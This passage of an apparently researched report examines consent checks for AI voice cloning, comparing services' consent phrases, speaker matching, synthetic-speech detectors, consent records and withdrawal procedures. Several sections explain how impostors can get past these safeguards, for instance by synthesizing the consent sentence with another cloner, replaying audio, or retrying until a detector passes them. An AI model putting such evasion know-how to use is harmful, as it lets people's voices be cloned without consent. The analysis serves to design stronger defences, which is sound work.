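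Each challenge works once, only for the customer account that requested it, and only for a short time. The expiry leaves less time to assemble an answer from older material. If the check fails, Speechify returns one of three error codes:

- `consent_phrase_mismatch`: the speaker misread the phrase.
- `consent_speaker_mismatch`: the speaker isn't the person in the sample.
- `consent_recording_unusable`: the file is unreadable, silent or has too little speech.

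Separate codes help an honest developer fix the problem, but a dishonest one can also use them to learn which check they failed. Login screens involve the same trade-off.

On September 23, 2026, Speechify switched off the old name-and-email form for every customer and every version of the API. It normally gives developers 12 months' notice, but shortened the period because it considered cloning without checking the speaker's consent "a safety liability". The change did not affect existing clones, so a voice that someone cloned in August with a typed name still works. The announcement concerns the API, so it is unclear whether Studio has changed since the Consumer Federation's tests.

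The new flow also dropped the email address without replacing it. The address was poor proof of consent, but it gave Speechify a way to reach the speaker. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* says the new record contains the recording of the phrase and the speaker's full name. Speechify can now show that someone read the phrase, but it may have no way to tell that person what happened next.

The API rejects voice-cloning requests from some jurisdictions, according to Speechify (2026), but it determines location from the internet address of the computer that sends the request, which for most business customers is a server. A speaker in a restricted jurisdiction could therefore still record a consent statement for a company whose server is elsewhere.

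Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published a different design called a "voice consent gate" in October 2025. A language model writes two sentences for each session. One states consent and names the cloning model, and the other is a neutral remark, about the weather or coffee for example, that adds a variety of vowels and consonants. The speaker reads both aloud, a speech recognizer compares the recording with the text, and the cloning model starts only if they match.

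In the basic version, the gate then uses the consent recording itself as the reference recording, so the model imitates the same voice that gave consent. The service therefore does not have to compare two recordings and choose a similarity threshold. Hugging Face also suggests a variant in which the speaker consents to the use of other recordings, such as clips already online. That variant does need a speaker match, which Hugging Face lists only as a possible future addition.

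The gate is demonstration code that anyone can copy and change. It can help developers who want to ask for consent, but others can remove it.

### The same sentence, recorded live

A fresh phrase is weaker evidence if the customer can upload the recording as a file, because the service cannot tell how the customer made it. Hugging Face therefore advises accepting audio only from a microphone, to prevent customers from submitting a manipulated piece of an older recording.

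xAI uses this approach on its website. The speaker reads a passphrase aloud while software transcribes it in real time, and the system then compares the speaker embedding of that clip with the embedding of the full recording. The company concludes that "you can't clone someone else's voice". That is more than the two checks can guarantee.

It is also doubtful that every customer goes through these checks. xAI says every custom voice does, but its API documentation for enterprise customers lists an audio file as the only required item and has no field for a passphrase or consent recording. xAI may rely on its contracts with these customers, or run a check that the documentation leaves out.

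xAI's *Clone your voice from 2 minutes of audio* gives an example passphrase of six unrelated words, beginning with "lantern" and "river". Such a phrase is good evidence that the speaker was there. It is also easy to check, since a recognizer with the same 2% error rate per word as before would get all six words right about 89% of the time. But saying the phrase doesn't express consent, and somebody could read it without knowing that a clone would follow.

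ElevenLabs has a stricter process for professional clones, which it fine-tunes on at least half an hour of speech. According to an older ElevenLabs announcement, the user has ten seconds to read a text prompt aloud, and the service compares that voice with the uploaded training audio. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice Clone (PVC)?* tells users to match the training audio in sound and speaking style when they record through the microphone. Users who fail every attempt can try again after 24 hours or ask the support team for help. This advice suggests that people sometimes fail verification with their own voices, perhaps because they recorded the training audio with a different microphone.

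ElevenLabs doesn't let a customer make a professional clone of another person's voice, even with that person's consent. Under the rule in *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*, the other person has to create and verify the clone in their own account and then share it through a private link. A studio will find this less convenient than uploading an actor's files. But opening an account, supplying the audio, reading the prompt and sending the link are all deliberate acts, and together they are arguably better evidence of agreement than one spoken sentence. The actor also controls the account that holds the voice.

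### The schemes compared

| Service | What it asks for | What it checks | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, instant clone | A confirmation of rights and consent | That the customer confirmed | That the speaker knows |
| Speechify API, before September 23, 2026 | A typed name and email address | That the customer supplied them | That the speaker knows |
| Speechify Studio, as tested by July 2026 | A ticked box, a typed name and a script read aloud | Not whether the words match the script | That the speaker knows |
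| Google Cloud | A fixed sentence and a separate recording | The prescribed sentence; no speaker match documented | That the consent is new; who will use the voice |
| OpenAI | A fixed sentence and a separate sample | Words and speaker match | That the consent is new; who will use the voice |
| Microsoft | A sentence naming speaker and company | Both names and speaker match | That the consent is new; that the speaker agrees and isn't merely aware |
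| Speechify API, now | A single-use phrase and a separate sample | Words, expiry and speaker match | That a person spoke the phrase live |
| Hugging Face gate | Two new sentences, preferably from a microphone | Words; the same audio serves as the sample | That a person, not a synthesizer, spoke |
| xAI, website | A passphrase read live | Words and speaker match | That the speaker agreed to a clone |
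| ElevenLabs, professional clone | A prompt read within ten seconds, in the speaker's own account | Speaker match | That the speaker is who the account says |

The table lists the services roughly from weaker to stronger evidence that the speaker took part. Ranking them by how clearly the speaker agrees to something would put Microsoft's sentence well above xAI's string of words, even though a customer can upload Microsoft's sentence from an old file.

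### When another system speaks the sentence

Hugging Face concedes that its gate is "not foolproof", because someone could produce the required sentence with another speech synthesizer. Every spoken scheme here has the same weakness. A new challenge sentence defeats an old recording, but someone who already has a clone of the voice can use it to generate that sentence too.

The usual checks, transcript matching and speaker matching, are poorly suited to catching a cloned statement. Current synthetic speech is clear enough for a recognizer to transcribe almost every word correctly, so the transcript will match. The speaker match will often succeed too, because cloning systems are built to produce the resemblance it measures. The clones that Kim and colleagues tested scored almost as high as genuine recordings, so a threshold low enough to accept most rightful speakers would also accept many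 of those clones.

Someone who can already clone a voice might still deceive a second service to get a better clone, or to get a consent record that would make the voice look authorized to a platform or a client. The forged record would worry me more if services treated these records as beyond dispute, but it could still mislead a court that has no other evidence.

Requiring spoken consent still stops people who have only a recording of the speaker and no other cloning tool. That group is shrinking, since anyone can download a model such as Qwen3-TTS. To stop people who can fake the statement with such a tool, a service has to test separately whether a living person is speaking.

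### Voices from a written description

OpenAI also lets customers generate a voice from a description in words, such as a calm adult with an American accent and a mid-range pitch. This method requires neither a voice sample nor a consent recording. It is open to all API customers, and an organization can create up to 100 voices. OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, but its documentation does not describe how it enforces the rule.

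The lighter treatment is mostly reasonable. OpenAI's guide lists nine qualities that a customer can describe, including accent, age, pitch and texture. If each had five distinguishable levels, there would be about two million combinations (5⁹), and thousands of people would share an average one. A description like that can't single out a private person the way a recording can. Famous voices are riskier because listeners already know them, so a loose resemblance may be enough to identify the speaker.

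OpenAI warns that these voices may not be unique, so a customer could also end up with a sound-alike by accident. In a dispute, the customer would have no consent statement to produce, but could produce the original description, which OpenAI returns with the voice ID and advises customers to keep. The description would show whether the customer had asked for a particular person's voice, but not whether they had that person in mind.

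### Whether reading a sentence is informed consent

A recording of the right person reading the sentence live proves that they said the words, but not that they understood what would follow or had a free choice.

None of the sentences above contains all the information that the GDPR or the Illinois act calls for. OpenAI's and Google's leave out the customer, the uses and the duration. Microsoft's includes the customer but has no end date and no purpose beyond creating and using a synthetic voice. Hugging Face says that its approach supports "informed consent", and its instructions to its language model use the same term. But the instructions require only a short, natural sentence with a phrase of agreement and the name of the cloning model, from which most people would learn very little.

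Letting a language model write the statement creates another problem, because the terms can change from one speaker to the next. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the speaker consents to the use of a model "today". Probably nobody meant to limit the permission to one day, but a speaker who later objected could reasonably point to the word.

The best defense of these short sentences is that they don't have to contain the terms. A signature doesn't either, and it counts because it sits at the bottom of a document that does. A service could explain the terms in writing first and treat the spoken sentence as the signature. Microsoft refers customers to a separate disclosure for voice talent. Speech has an advantage over a signature, because a company can't easily hide the words "synthetic voice" from someone who has to say them aloud. Lehrman and Sage might have asked questions if their scripts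 had contained those words.

A statement could keep that advantage and still be new each time if it combined settled terms with a few random words. For example, a speaker might read, "I, Maria Lopez, agree that Northside Books may use a synthetic copy of my voice for one audiobook, until June 30, 2027. Copper, meadow, seven." The service would require the names, the date, the words of agreement and the random ending, but could allow mistakes elsewhere. The statement takes somewhat longer to read than a passphrase, but the extra time seems reasonable for a permission that may last years.

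The wording of a consent statement can't show whether the speaker was pressured into reading it. An employee may read it perfectly because a manager is standing next to the microphone. A message sent to the speaker afterward, with a copy of the terms and a way to withdraw, would give them a chance to object in private, but the service needs contact details to send it. Speakers may also have to read a statement they don't understand. OpenAI's list of phrases, for example, has no Turkish or Arabic version for people who speak only one of those languages.

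Requiring spoken consent also excludes some of the people with the best reasons to want a clone. xAI advertises its feature for people who have lost the ability to speak, yet it requires a passphrase and says that nobody can clone a voice from a pre-existing recording. People who expect to lose their speech can make a clone beforehand, but those who have already lost it can't read the required sentence aloud, even if they have hours of old recordings and clearly want to use them. A service needs another way for them to consent, such as a video call in which they confirm the request by typing or using an eye-tracking device while a staff member checks their identity.

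## Checking that the right living person is speaking

A consent recording can contain the right words but come from the wrong person or a machine. Before making a clone, a service therefore has to compare the voice in the consent recording with the voice in the reference recording. It also has to judge whether a person spoke the words live, a loudspeaker played them, or a synthesizer generated them. The technology for comparing voices is mature and cheap. Telling a living speaker from a machine is much harder, and cloning services say little about how they do it or whether they do it at all.

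### Matching the two voices

The service computes a speaker embedding from each recording and accepts the pair if their similarity reaches a threshold. Many systems adjust the score first, because some voices score fairly high against everybody. A common adjustment, called s-norm, also scores each recording against a fixed group of strangers:

s′ = ½ [ (s − μ₁)/σ₁ + (s − μ₂)/σ₂ ]

Here, s is the original similarity, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each recording's scores against the strangers. The adjusted score measures how much more alike the two recordings are than would be expected by chance.

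Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) used a matcher of this kind in *ASVspoof 5*, the latest in a series of public competitions on detecting fake speech. Its equal error rate was 5% on real speakers who had recorded themselves with their own equipment. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) reports a rate of 2.25% for the averaged scores of several matchers on another collection.

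None of this helps if the match isn't switched on. Speechify had defined a refusal code for mismatched speakers before its API began to return it. Until then the API checked only the words spoken, so a customer could read the phrase aloud and clone somebody else. In its API change notice, Speechify warns developers who had tested their software by reading the phrase themselves against another person's sample that the request will now fail. Those developers could have spotted the gap, because their tests had succeeded when the API should have refused them. An auditor should submit a mismatched pair to check that the API refuses it, because a refusal code may be documented before it is in use.

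Until September 23, 2026, Speechify also let API customers skip the match by sending a typed name and email address instead of a recording. None of its current refusal codes covers replayed or synthetic speech, though the company may test for them without saying so. Its web console requires a working microphone for the consent phrase, according to Speechify's guide to voice cloning, but API customers send a recording.

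### Why a good clone passes the match

Developers judge cloning systems partly by speaker similarity, the same score the consent check relies on, so a good clone will, more or less by definition, register as a match for the real speaker.

Micheletto, Orru and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Voice Command Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition Systems*, cloned the voices of 30 Italian speakers, using about 90 seconds of clean speech from each, and tested the clones on two open-source speaker matchers. With the threshold set to pass 99% of genuine recordings, about 94% of the clones also passed. Adding a transcript check that tolerated one error reduced the pass rate to 50% for clones and 67% for genuine recordings. The phrases were very short voice commands, which were probably harder to transcribe than a full consent sentence would be.

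Forensic examiners have the same problem in court. They report a likelihood ratio, which says how much better the evidence E fits one speaker than two:

LR = p(E | same speaker) / p(E | different speakers)

Both possibilities assume that a human spoke. A clone is a third possibility, and if it's good, p(E | clone) is close to p(E | same speaker), so the evidence can't distinguish the clone from the speaker. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Speaker, Not Human* with a practicing examiner in the Czech Republic, who knew that some recordings might be synthetic. Four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Four ElevenLabs clones received 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002, and the examiner didn't flag the first two as possibly synthetic. Four clones are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but the service that made them dates from 2024, and current clones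 are unlikely to be easier to detect.

Some evidence, however, shows that many clones differ measurably from the real voice. Gerstner (2026), in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, used a speaker matcher that had not been trained on fakes to separate real clips of a person from synthetic ones. A random real clip scored higher than a random fake 91% of the time on deepfakes collected online, and 98% of the time on a newer set of 46 people. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, those figures correspond to equal error rates of about 17% and 7%. But three other matchers did worse on the online deepfakes, at 74% to 85%. Gerstner also compared each clip with recordings known to be genuine, whereas a consent service usually has only the sample that the customer supplied.

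### Ten thousand requests

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 200 of them from impostors, and its speaker match has a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 2%. If the impostors read the phrase in their own voices, the service wrongly accepts 2 of them and wrongly refuses 196 of the 9,800 rightful speakers. The share of impostors falls from 2% of all requests to 0.02% of accepted requests.

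Now suppose the impostors send synthetic consent recordings and 80% of those pass, a lower rate than the 94% that Micheletto and colleagues found. The service accepts 160 of the 200 and still refuses the same 196 rightful speakers. Impostors make up 1.6% of the accepted requests, so the match provides almost no protection. The service's safety depends mostly on whether it can recognize synthetic speech.

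### How detectors work

A replayed recording has passed through a loudspeaker, and usually a second room, before it reaches the microphone. Small loudspeakers weaken low frequencies and add distortion, and the second room adds echo to any already in the recording. A replay detector learns to recognize these traces from examples. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) included a contest for detecting replayed speech, with simulated rooms, and *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) notes that replay requires only consumer devices.

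ASVspoof 5 has no contest for detecting playback. In its telephone scenario, fake speech enters the line directly, without passing through a loudspeaker or a room, so its results don't show how well a service can detect playback. Playback matters even when each request has a new phrase, because an impostor can synthesize that phrase and play it into the microphone.

Synthetic-speech detectors are classifiers trained on recordings labeled real or fake. AASIST, a standard detector, takes in four seconds of sound as 64,000 numbers and looks for relationships between different moments and frequency bands that occur in fakes but not in human speech. Most of the best recent detectors are instead built on a large model that has already learned the general structure of speech from huge quantities of real recordings and is then trained further to spot fakes.

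Speech generators leave different traces, so a detector can do well on one generator's output and fail on another's. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. MeloTTS tends to add faint periodic patterns at high frequencies. Maya1 builds speech from discrete codes, which leaves rounding errors.

The detector returns a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff. ASVspoof 5 ranks detectors with a cost function:

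DCF(τ) = β · P_miss(τ) + P_fa(τ)

P_miss is the share of real speech that the detector refuses at threshold τ, and P_fa is the share of fakes that it accepts. The weight β depends on how bad each error is and how common fakes are. The organizers assumed that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as refusing a real recording and that 5% of recordings are fake, so β = (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. For the service in the example, with 2% impostors and the same tenfold ratio, β is 4.9, and the detector should be more lenient. If a wrongly cloned voice counts as a hundred times as bad as a wrong refusal, β falls to 0.49 and the detector should be much stricter.

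A detector can separate real speech from fakes well and still fail if its scores don't suit the threshold. In the open contest, where teams could use outside data, the entry that best separated the two gave scores between 0 and 1. The preset threshold was −log(1.9), or about −0.64, so the entry would have accepted every recording. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report in *ASVspoof 5*, their paper on the results, that a simple conversion of the scores fixed most of the problem.

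### Familiar and unfamiliar fakes

The main ASVspoof 5 test had about 139,000 real and 542,000 fake recordings. The fakes came from 16 kinds of attack that were absent from the official training data. Four of the top five teams in the open contest later ran their detectors on a sample of this test and on five other collections. Their equal error rates were between 3.3% and 4.3% on the ASVspoof 5 sample. On the other five collections, 19 of the 20 error rates were above 10%, and the highest was 26.6%. One of those collections dates from 2015, so even old fakes can be unfamiliar to a detector.

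Detectors have improved greatly since that contest. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.14% on the full ASVspoof 5 test; the best contest result was more than 18 times higher. In October 2026, Neural Defend's models led Podonos's ranking of commercial detectors, with three errors in 4,524 files and no missed fakes, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). A service that can buy a detector this good has much less reason to accept synthetic consent statements.

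Many services will use an open detector, though, and those can fail badly on speech from recent synthesizers. Singh and colleagues generated 12,000 clips with three systems from 2024 and 2025 and tested three open detectors on them. The table gives equal error rates and, in brackets, the share of real speech refused when the detector lets only 1% of fakes through.

| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
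|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-MesoNet | 27% (68%) | 36% (55%) | 17% (27%) |
| XLS-R-SLS | 7% (16%) | 18% (63%) | 27% (85%) |
| SSL-AASIST | 9% (17%) | 20% (74%) | 23% (50%) |

SSL-AASIST had reached 0.82% on an ASVspoof 2021 test. The detector that did best on Dia2 did worst on MeloTTS. Singh and colleagues work for UncovAI, which sells a detector that did well on all three systems.

Other tests show the same unevenness. In *RVCBench* (2026), AASIST's equal error rate ranged from 0% on one cloning model to 57% on another, which is worse than guessing. Newer models aren't always harder to detect, since Fish S2 and Higgs TTS3, apparently the later versions in their families, were far easier to detect than their predecessors. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their listening game was right 94.5% of the time overall but only 83.7% on speech from autoregressive language models, which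 generate speech slice by slice and dominate open-source cloning.

In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), the detector's error rate depended more on what generated the speech than on how it was transmitted. Its equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 was 3.6% overall, ranging from 0.5% to 7.7% across attacks but only from about 2.9% to 4.5% across types of audio compression.

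YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, was the hardest attack to detect both in that test and for the better ASVspoof 5 entries. But the two forensic examiners in the study by Malinka and colleagues caught 94% of its English sentences by ear, compared with only 65% of those from ElevenLabs. People and detectors seem to miss different fakes, so sending doubtful recordings to a trained listener could help, though it would not settle every case. On the Czech recordings, one examiner recognized every genuine sentence but missed 12 of 16 from full ElevenLabs clones. The other caught all 16 clones but called 11 of 16 genuine sentences fake.

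### What a detector adds

One of the retested ASVspoof 5 entries had an equal error rate of 3.30% on the contest's own audio and 13.37% on deepfakes collected online. The results below come from applying those rates to the 10,000 requests, assuming that the detector's errors are independent of the matcher's.

| Checks | Impostors accepted, of 200 | Rightful speakers refused, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
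| Match only, impostors use their own voices | 2 | 196 |
| Match only, impostors use clones | 160 | 196 |
| Match and detector, familiar audio | 5 | 513 |
| Match and detector, unfamiliar audio | 21 | 1,480 |

Even the weaker result removes most of the impostors. But rightful speakers outnumber impostors by so much that, with familiar audio, they make up about seven in ten of the people refused. If a service used the XLS-R-SLS detector against MeloTTS and let only 1% of fakes pass, it would refuse roughly 8,400 of the 9,800 rightful speakers, which would make it unworkable.

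The error rates in the unfamiliar row are also optimistic, because an equal error rate is measured at the threshold that makes the two types of error equally frequent on that test. A live service has to pick its threshold in advance.

Retries also raise the chance that a synthetic recording will pass. With familiar audio, a recording has about a 2.6% chance of passing both checks on a single attempt (0.8 × 0.033), and a 23% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Using a new challenge for each attempt doesn't prevent this, so the service also needs to limit failed attempts per voice as well as per account.

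### Who gets refused

An average refusal rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 980 of the 9,800 rightful speakers have an accent for which the matcher's false rejection rate is 8%. They would account for 78 of the 196 wrong refusals, and the rate for everyone else would be 1.3%, but the overall rate would still be 2%.

*Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) found that a widely used speaker-matching benchmark produced worse results for women and for people from outside the United States. The transcript check can add its own bias. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2020) found that five commercial recognizers got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Recognizers have improved since, but a service shouldn't assume the gap has closed.

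There is much less evidence on how accents affect detectors of synthetic speech. The ASVspoof contests have used only English, and Wang and colleagues warn that detection may get worse in a language the detector hasn't trained on. One proposed remedy is to add synthetic English with foreign accents to the training data. When Micheletto and colleagues ran an older detector on their Italian speakers, it rejected 40% of the genuine recordings. Accent may not have been the cause, because the clips were also very short and came from phones. The same detector missed 4% to 7% of fakes in the male-voice conditions and 17% to 35% in the female-voice ones. This gap is a different kind of unfairness, because it leaves some people less protected from impostors.

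People with speech impairments have particular reason to worry about being refused. Someone whose illness has changed their voice may not match their earlier recordings. Even a perfect detector will reject someone who speaks through a device, because the speech is synthetic. Gerstner sets aside such legitimate uses when testing for fakes, but a consent service can't. It needs a way to verify people that doesn't depend on their voice, and it should publish refusal rates by accent, language, sex and speech impairment so that others can see who needs that alternative.

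### Evidence beyond the voice

An identity document shows a name and a face, but not a voice. The Consumer Federation of America complains that Speechify doesn't verify the identity of people who open accounts. Verifying it would make abusers easier to trace, but it wouldn't establish consent, because the account holder often isn't the speaker. To connect a document to a voice, the service needs video of the speaker reading the phrase, so that it can compare the face with the document and the lips with the sound. The service then holds a name, a face and a voiceprint together, and leaking all three would be much worse than leaking a voice alone. People without identity documents or a camera can't complete the check, and impostors can fake video too. Müller and Choong mention a fraud in which a deepfaked video call cost the victim $25 million.

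Device attestation is less intrusive. A phone's secure hardware signs a statement that an unmodified copy of the service's app made the recording on an unmodified phone. This makes it hard to substitute an audio file, but it doesn't show whether the voice came from a person or from a loudspeaker held near the phone. It also excludes people with old phones or no phone.

A call-back may be the most worthwhile check, provided the number comes from somewhere other than the customer, such as an actor's agent or union. The speaker only has to confirm or object, so poor phone audio doesn't matter, and somebody who can't speak can answer by text. Suppose a call-back stops 90% of the impostors who pass the speaker match and fails to reach 5% of the rightful speakers. If the service used no detector and called everyone who passed the match, it would accept 16 impostors and refuse 676 rightful speakers.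 Both numbers are lower than the detector's on unfamiliar audio. The service could also call only the people the detector flags, which would mean about 1,400 calls. It would then accept 35 impostors and refuse 260 rightful speakers, whereas refusing everyone flagged would accept 21 impostors and refuse 1,480 rightful speakers. The call-back rates are invented, but calling flagged people should remain better than refusing them automatically even if the rates are quite different.

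The service may have no independent phone number for a private person. It could ask for one and check it against a phone company's records, but that would mean collecting more personal data from someone who may never have wanted a clone.

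## Recording what was agreed and switching a voice off

Once a service knows that the right person gave consent, it has to store what they agreed to in a form its software can use. A signed PDF may satisfy a court, but the server that generates speech won't process it. A good consent record can settle a later dispute and also lets the server check whether the speaker allowed each customer's request.

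### The fields of a consent record

Take Maria Lopez's imagined consent to an audiobook by Northside Books. Her record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why the service needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Maria Lopez, with her own email address and phone number | To reach her, and to recognize her if she withdraws |
| Recording | Her spoken statement, the phrase she had to read and the results of the checks | To prove that she agreed |
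| Date | January 11, 2027 | To know which terms she saw |
| Permitted user | Northside Books' account | To refuse everyone else |
| Purposes | One named audiobook | To refuse other uses |
| Languages | English | To refuse speech that she may be unable to check |
| Expiry | June 30, 2027 | To stop without anyone having to ask |
| Right to sublicense | None | To stop Northside from passing the voice on |
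| Voices | The ID of every voice made under this consent | To find them all when she withdraws |
| Status | Active, suspended or withdrawn, with the time of each change | To decide today's requests |

The contact details should come from Lopez herself, since a dishonest customer could supply its own. The purpose has to be narrow enough to exclude some uses. Workflow Corporation, which runs a cloning product called Voice Buddy, tells customers in its *Voice Cloning and Biometric Data Notice* (2026) that "marketing" is too vague, but that advertisements for the company's own products on its own channels are specific enough.

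Sublicensing means passing the permission on to somebody else. Equity NZ's *Voice Actor Generative AI Agreement* (2025), a model contract from New Zealand's performers' union, forbids the client to license, sell or transfer the original recordings to a third party without the actor's written permission. It also forbids any deal to use the voice for AI without the actor's knowledge and consent. A cloning service can refuse to generate speech for an account that isn't listed in the consent record, but it can't control what a client does with files on its own disk.

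The records that large providers describe contain much less. Microsoft's *Consents* lists the speaker, company, project, creation date, status and a free-text description, with no field for purposes, expiry or sublicensing. Its language field holds the language of the consent statement, not the languages the clone may speak. OpenAI's record has an identifier, a label, the language of the phrase and the creation time, according to MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::audio-voice_consents-consent_id*, the manual for a programming library. The label in the example is a person's name, but the customer can change it later, so only the recording is good evidence of who spoke.

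A server could not determine from either record that Lopez agreed only to an audiobook. Workflow Corporation comes closest to a full list, because it tells customers to get written consent covering the people involved, the uses, the duration, any sharing and the way to withdraw. But Voice Buddy collects none of this, and the company says it has no consent record and relies on the customer's word.

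### Checking every request

A check at creation can't catch anything that changes afterward. To catch later changes, the service has to consult the record whenever a customer asks for speech. For a request q at time t, the rule is:

allow(q, t) = active(t) ∧ t < expiry ∧ user(q) ∈ U ∧ language(q) ∈ L ∧ purpose(q) ∈ P

Here ∧ means "and", and U, L and P are the permitted users, languages and purposes. Any failed condition is enough to refuse a request. The first three conditions need only a database lookup, which takes very little computation compared with generating the audio. Software can also identify the language of a text fairly reliably.

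Many services store audio that customers request often, so the server has to check consent before it looks in that store. Otherwise, it will keep delivering the most popular sentences in a withdrawn voice. Servers may also cache an approval to save lookups. Caching it for 60 seconds is tolerable, since a withdrawn voice then stays available for up to a minute, but caching it for a day is not.

Purpose is the hardest condition to check, because the same words can serve different purposes. Customers can declare a purpose with each request, but they can lie. ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026) describes a partial remedy for its Voice Library, a marketplace where people share clones of their own voices with other customers. An owner can turn on "Live Moderation", which checks whether the text of a request falls into a prohibited category, though ElevenLabs doesn't guarantee that it will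 catch everything. If the owner changes the setting later, the change applies only to customers who add the voice afterward, so an owner who discovers a problem can't tighten the setting for the customers already causing it.

A text filter will also make mistakes, such as blocking a stump speech in a novel about an election or missing a political advertisement that contains no political words. For an audiobook, a better check is to have the customer upload the manuscript first, so that the service generates speech only from text that appears in it.

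### An audiobook, an advertisement and a withdrawal

Suppose Lopez's service applies the full rule and holds the manuscript.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 3 | Northside requests chapter one | Allowed |
| February 20 | Northside requests a sample chapter in Spanish | Refused: language |
| March 2, 14:00 | Northside requests a 30-second advertisement for a candidate | Refused: purpose |
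| March 2, 14:10 | Northside sends the same text labeled "chapter twelve" | Refused: not in the manuscript |
| March 9, 10:00 | Lopez withdraws | Voice disabled |
| March 9, 10:02 | Northside requests the real chapter twelve | Refused: consent withdrawn |

A service that checked consent only when the voice was created would have generated everything in the table, including the advertisement. The March 2 refusals are also worth reporting to Lopez, because a relabeled advertisement is hard to explain as an accident and may be why she withdraws her consent.

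The withdrawal leaves Northside with eleven finished chapters. Its contract with Lopez and the law determine whether it may publish them. The cloning service should stop generating speech and leave that question to Northside and Lopez, since it is in no position to decide it. A publisher that doesn't want to be left with most of a book could agree with the speaker in advance on what happens to finished chapters if the speaker withdraws consent.

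### Who can ask for a shutdown

Lopez may have trouble withdrawing at all, because the delete commands are for customers and require credentials that Northside has but Lopez doesn't. OpenAI's *Delete voice consent*, Speechify's *Delete Voice* and Typecast's *Delete Custom Voice* all require the account's API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. Microsoft's *Endpoints*, which covers removing a deployed custom voice, requires the account's key or a login token.

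She can write to the company instead, but it may not handle her request itself. Under Resemble AI's *Data Processing Agreement* (2026), the company forwards a speaker's request to the customer and doesn't reply to the speaker unless the customer tells it to or the law requires it. ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy* (2026) offers an online form for requesting deletion and withdrawing consent, with an identity check. But the policy excludes data that ElevenLabs handles for business customers and refers people with questions about that data to the customer.

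This arrangement comes from European data protection law, which distinguishes between a controller, who decides why to use personal data, and a processor, who follows the controller's instructions. A cloning company that acts as a processor therefore has some reason not to overrule its customer. But the speaker's request then goes to the company she wants to stop. A standing instruction could fix this. Resemble AI can already suspend a voice when the customer asks, so its contract could require every customer to agree in advance to suspension whenever the speaker asks.

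Workflow Corporation takes complaints and erasure requests directly from speakers, who need no account and don't have to know which customer cloned them. It promises to acknowledge a complaint within two business days and to act on an erasure request within 30 days, and it can disable the voice while it investigates. ElevenLabs lets the public report abuse, but its rule that people must create professional clones in their own accounts helps more, because speakers can then delete the clones themselves.

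The service also has to know that the request comes from the speaker. The simplest method is to send Lopez a private withdrawal link when she consents. If she loses it, the service can write to the address on record or compare her reading of a new phrase with the consent recording. An impostor with a good clone might pass the voice comparison, but could only turn the voice off.

That power can still do damage. A rival could interrupt an audiobook series, and someone who speaks through a device could suddenly lose their voice. Because the service can undo a suspension, it makes sense to suspend a voice on modest evidence but ask for stronger evidence before deleting anything. For a speech device, the service should contact the user before doing either.

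People who never consented have no consent record to cite, so Workflow Corporation asks them for a link, a file, a date or the name under which the audio appeared. It does not run speaker matching on its customers' audio, which is good for privacy but means its staff cannot search the stored voices by sound.

### Disabling first, deleting later

Stopping a voice takes seconds, but erasing every copy can take months. A service that waits until it can do everything leaves the clone running in the meantime. A sensible order is:

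1. Mark the consent as withdrawn and disable every voice ID under it.
2. End live sessions, and cancel queued jobs and training runs.
3. Tell every customer who can use the voice that it has stopped.
4. Delete the recordings, embeddings, fine-tuned weights, previews and stored audio.
5. Pass the request to any other company that holds a copy.
6. Let the backups expire. If engineers restore one before then, they should apply all later withdrawals again, or the voice will come back.
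7. Tell the speaker what is gone and what remains, and keep proof of the consent and the withdrawal.

A customer can delete a consent recording, and OpenAI confirms that the recording is gone, but its instructions don't cover the voices that depend on it. The voice description in OpenAI's *Create voice* doesn't include the consent identifier either. OpenAI may keep the link internally and disable the voices, but customers shouldn't rely on that. Because one consent can support several voices, a customer should keep its own list of the voices tied to each consent and delete each one separately.

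OpenAI warns that a "deleted or revoked" voice can produce a 404 error, the code for something a server can't find. The same code can appear when the consent belongs to another project or the account lacks access to custom voices. A customer's software therefore can't tell a withdrawal from a configuration mistake, and an engineer might spend time trying to fix a voice whose owner has withdrawn consent. A separate code for withdrawn consent would prevent this confusion.

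With OpenAI, software chooses the voice when a live session starts and has to open a new session to change it. If the service checks consent only at the start, a long phone call could continue in the cloned voice after the speaker withdraws consent. The documentation doesn't cover whether revocation interrupts a running session, so customers should be ready to end it themselves.

Microsoft's consent record can have the status "Disabling" or "Disabled", but Microsoft doesn't explain either term, and the list of statuses appears to be a general one for several kinds of resource. These statuses therefore don't show that a speaker's withdrawal disables anything.

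### What deletion leaves behind

*Your right to get your data deleted*, a guide from the ICO, the British privacy regulator, explains that someone who withdraws consent can often also ask for their data to be erased. But deleting a voice may not erase its data immediately. Typecast, for example, cancels any training still under way and "soft-deletes" the voice, which usually means that the voice disappears from the account while the data stays for some time. Typecast's instructions give no date for erasing the data.

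Workflow Corporation is unusually open about what its delete button leaves behind. Deleting a voice erases the uploaded clips and the preview, although the company can recover them for seven days. Audio that customers have already generated remains. For professional clones, so do an adapter fine-tuned on the voice and a file with the text of every script in the training set. Deleting the customer's whole workspace removes that file, but the adapter remains until an employee removes it.

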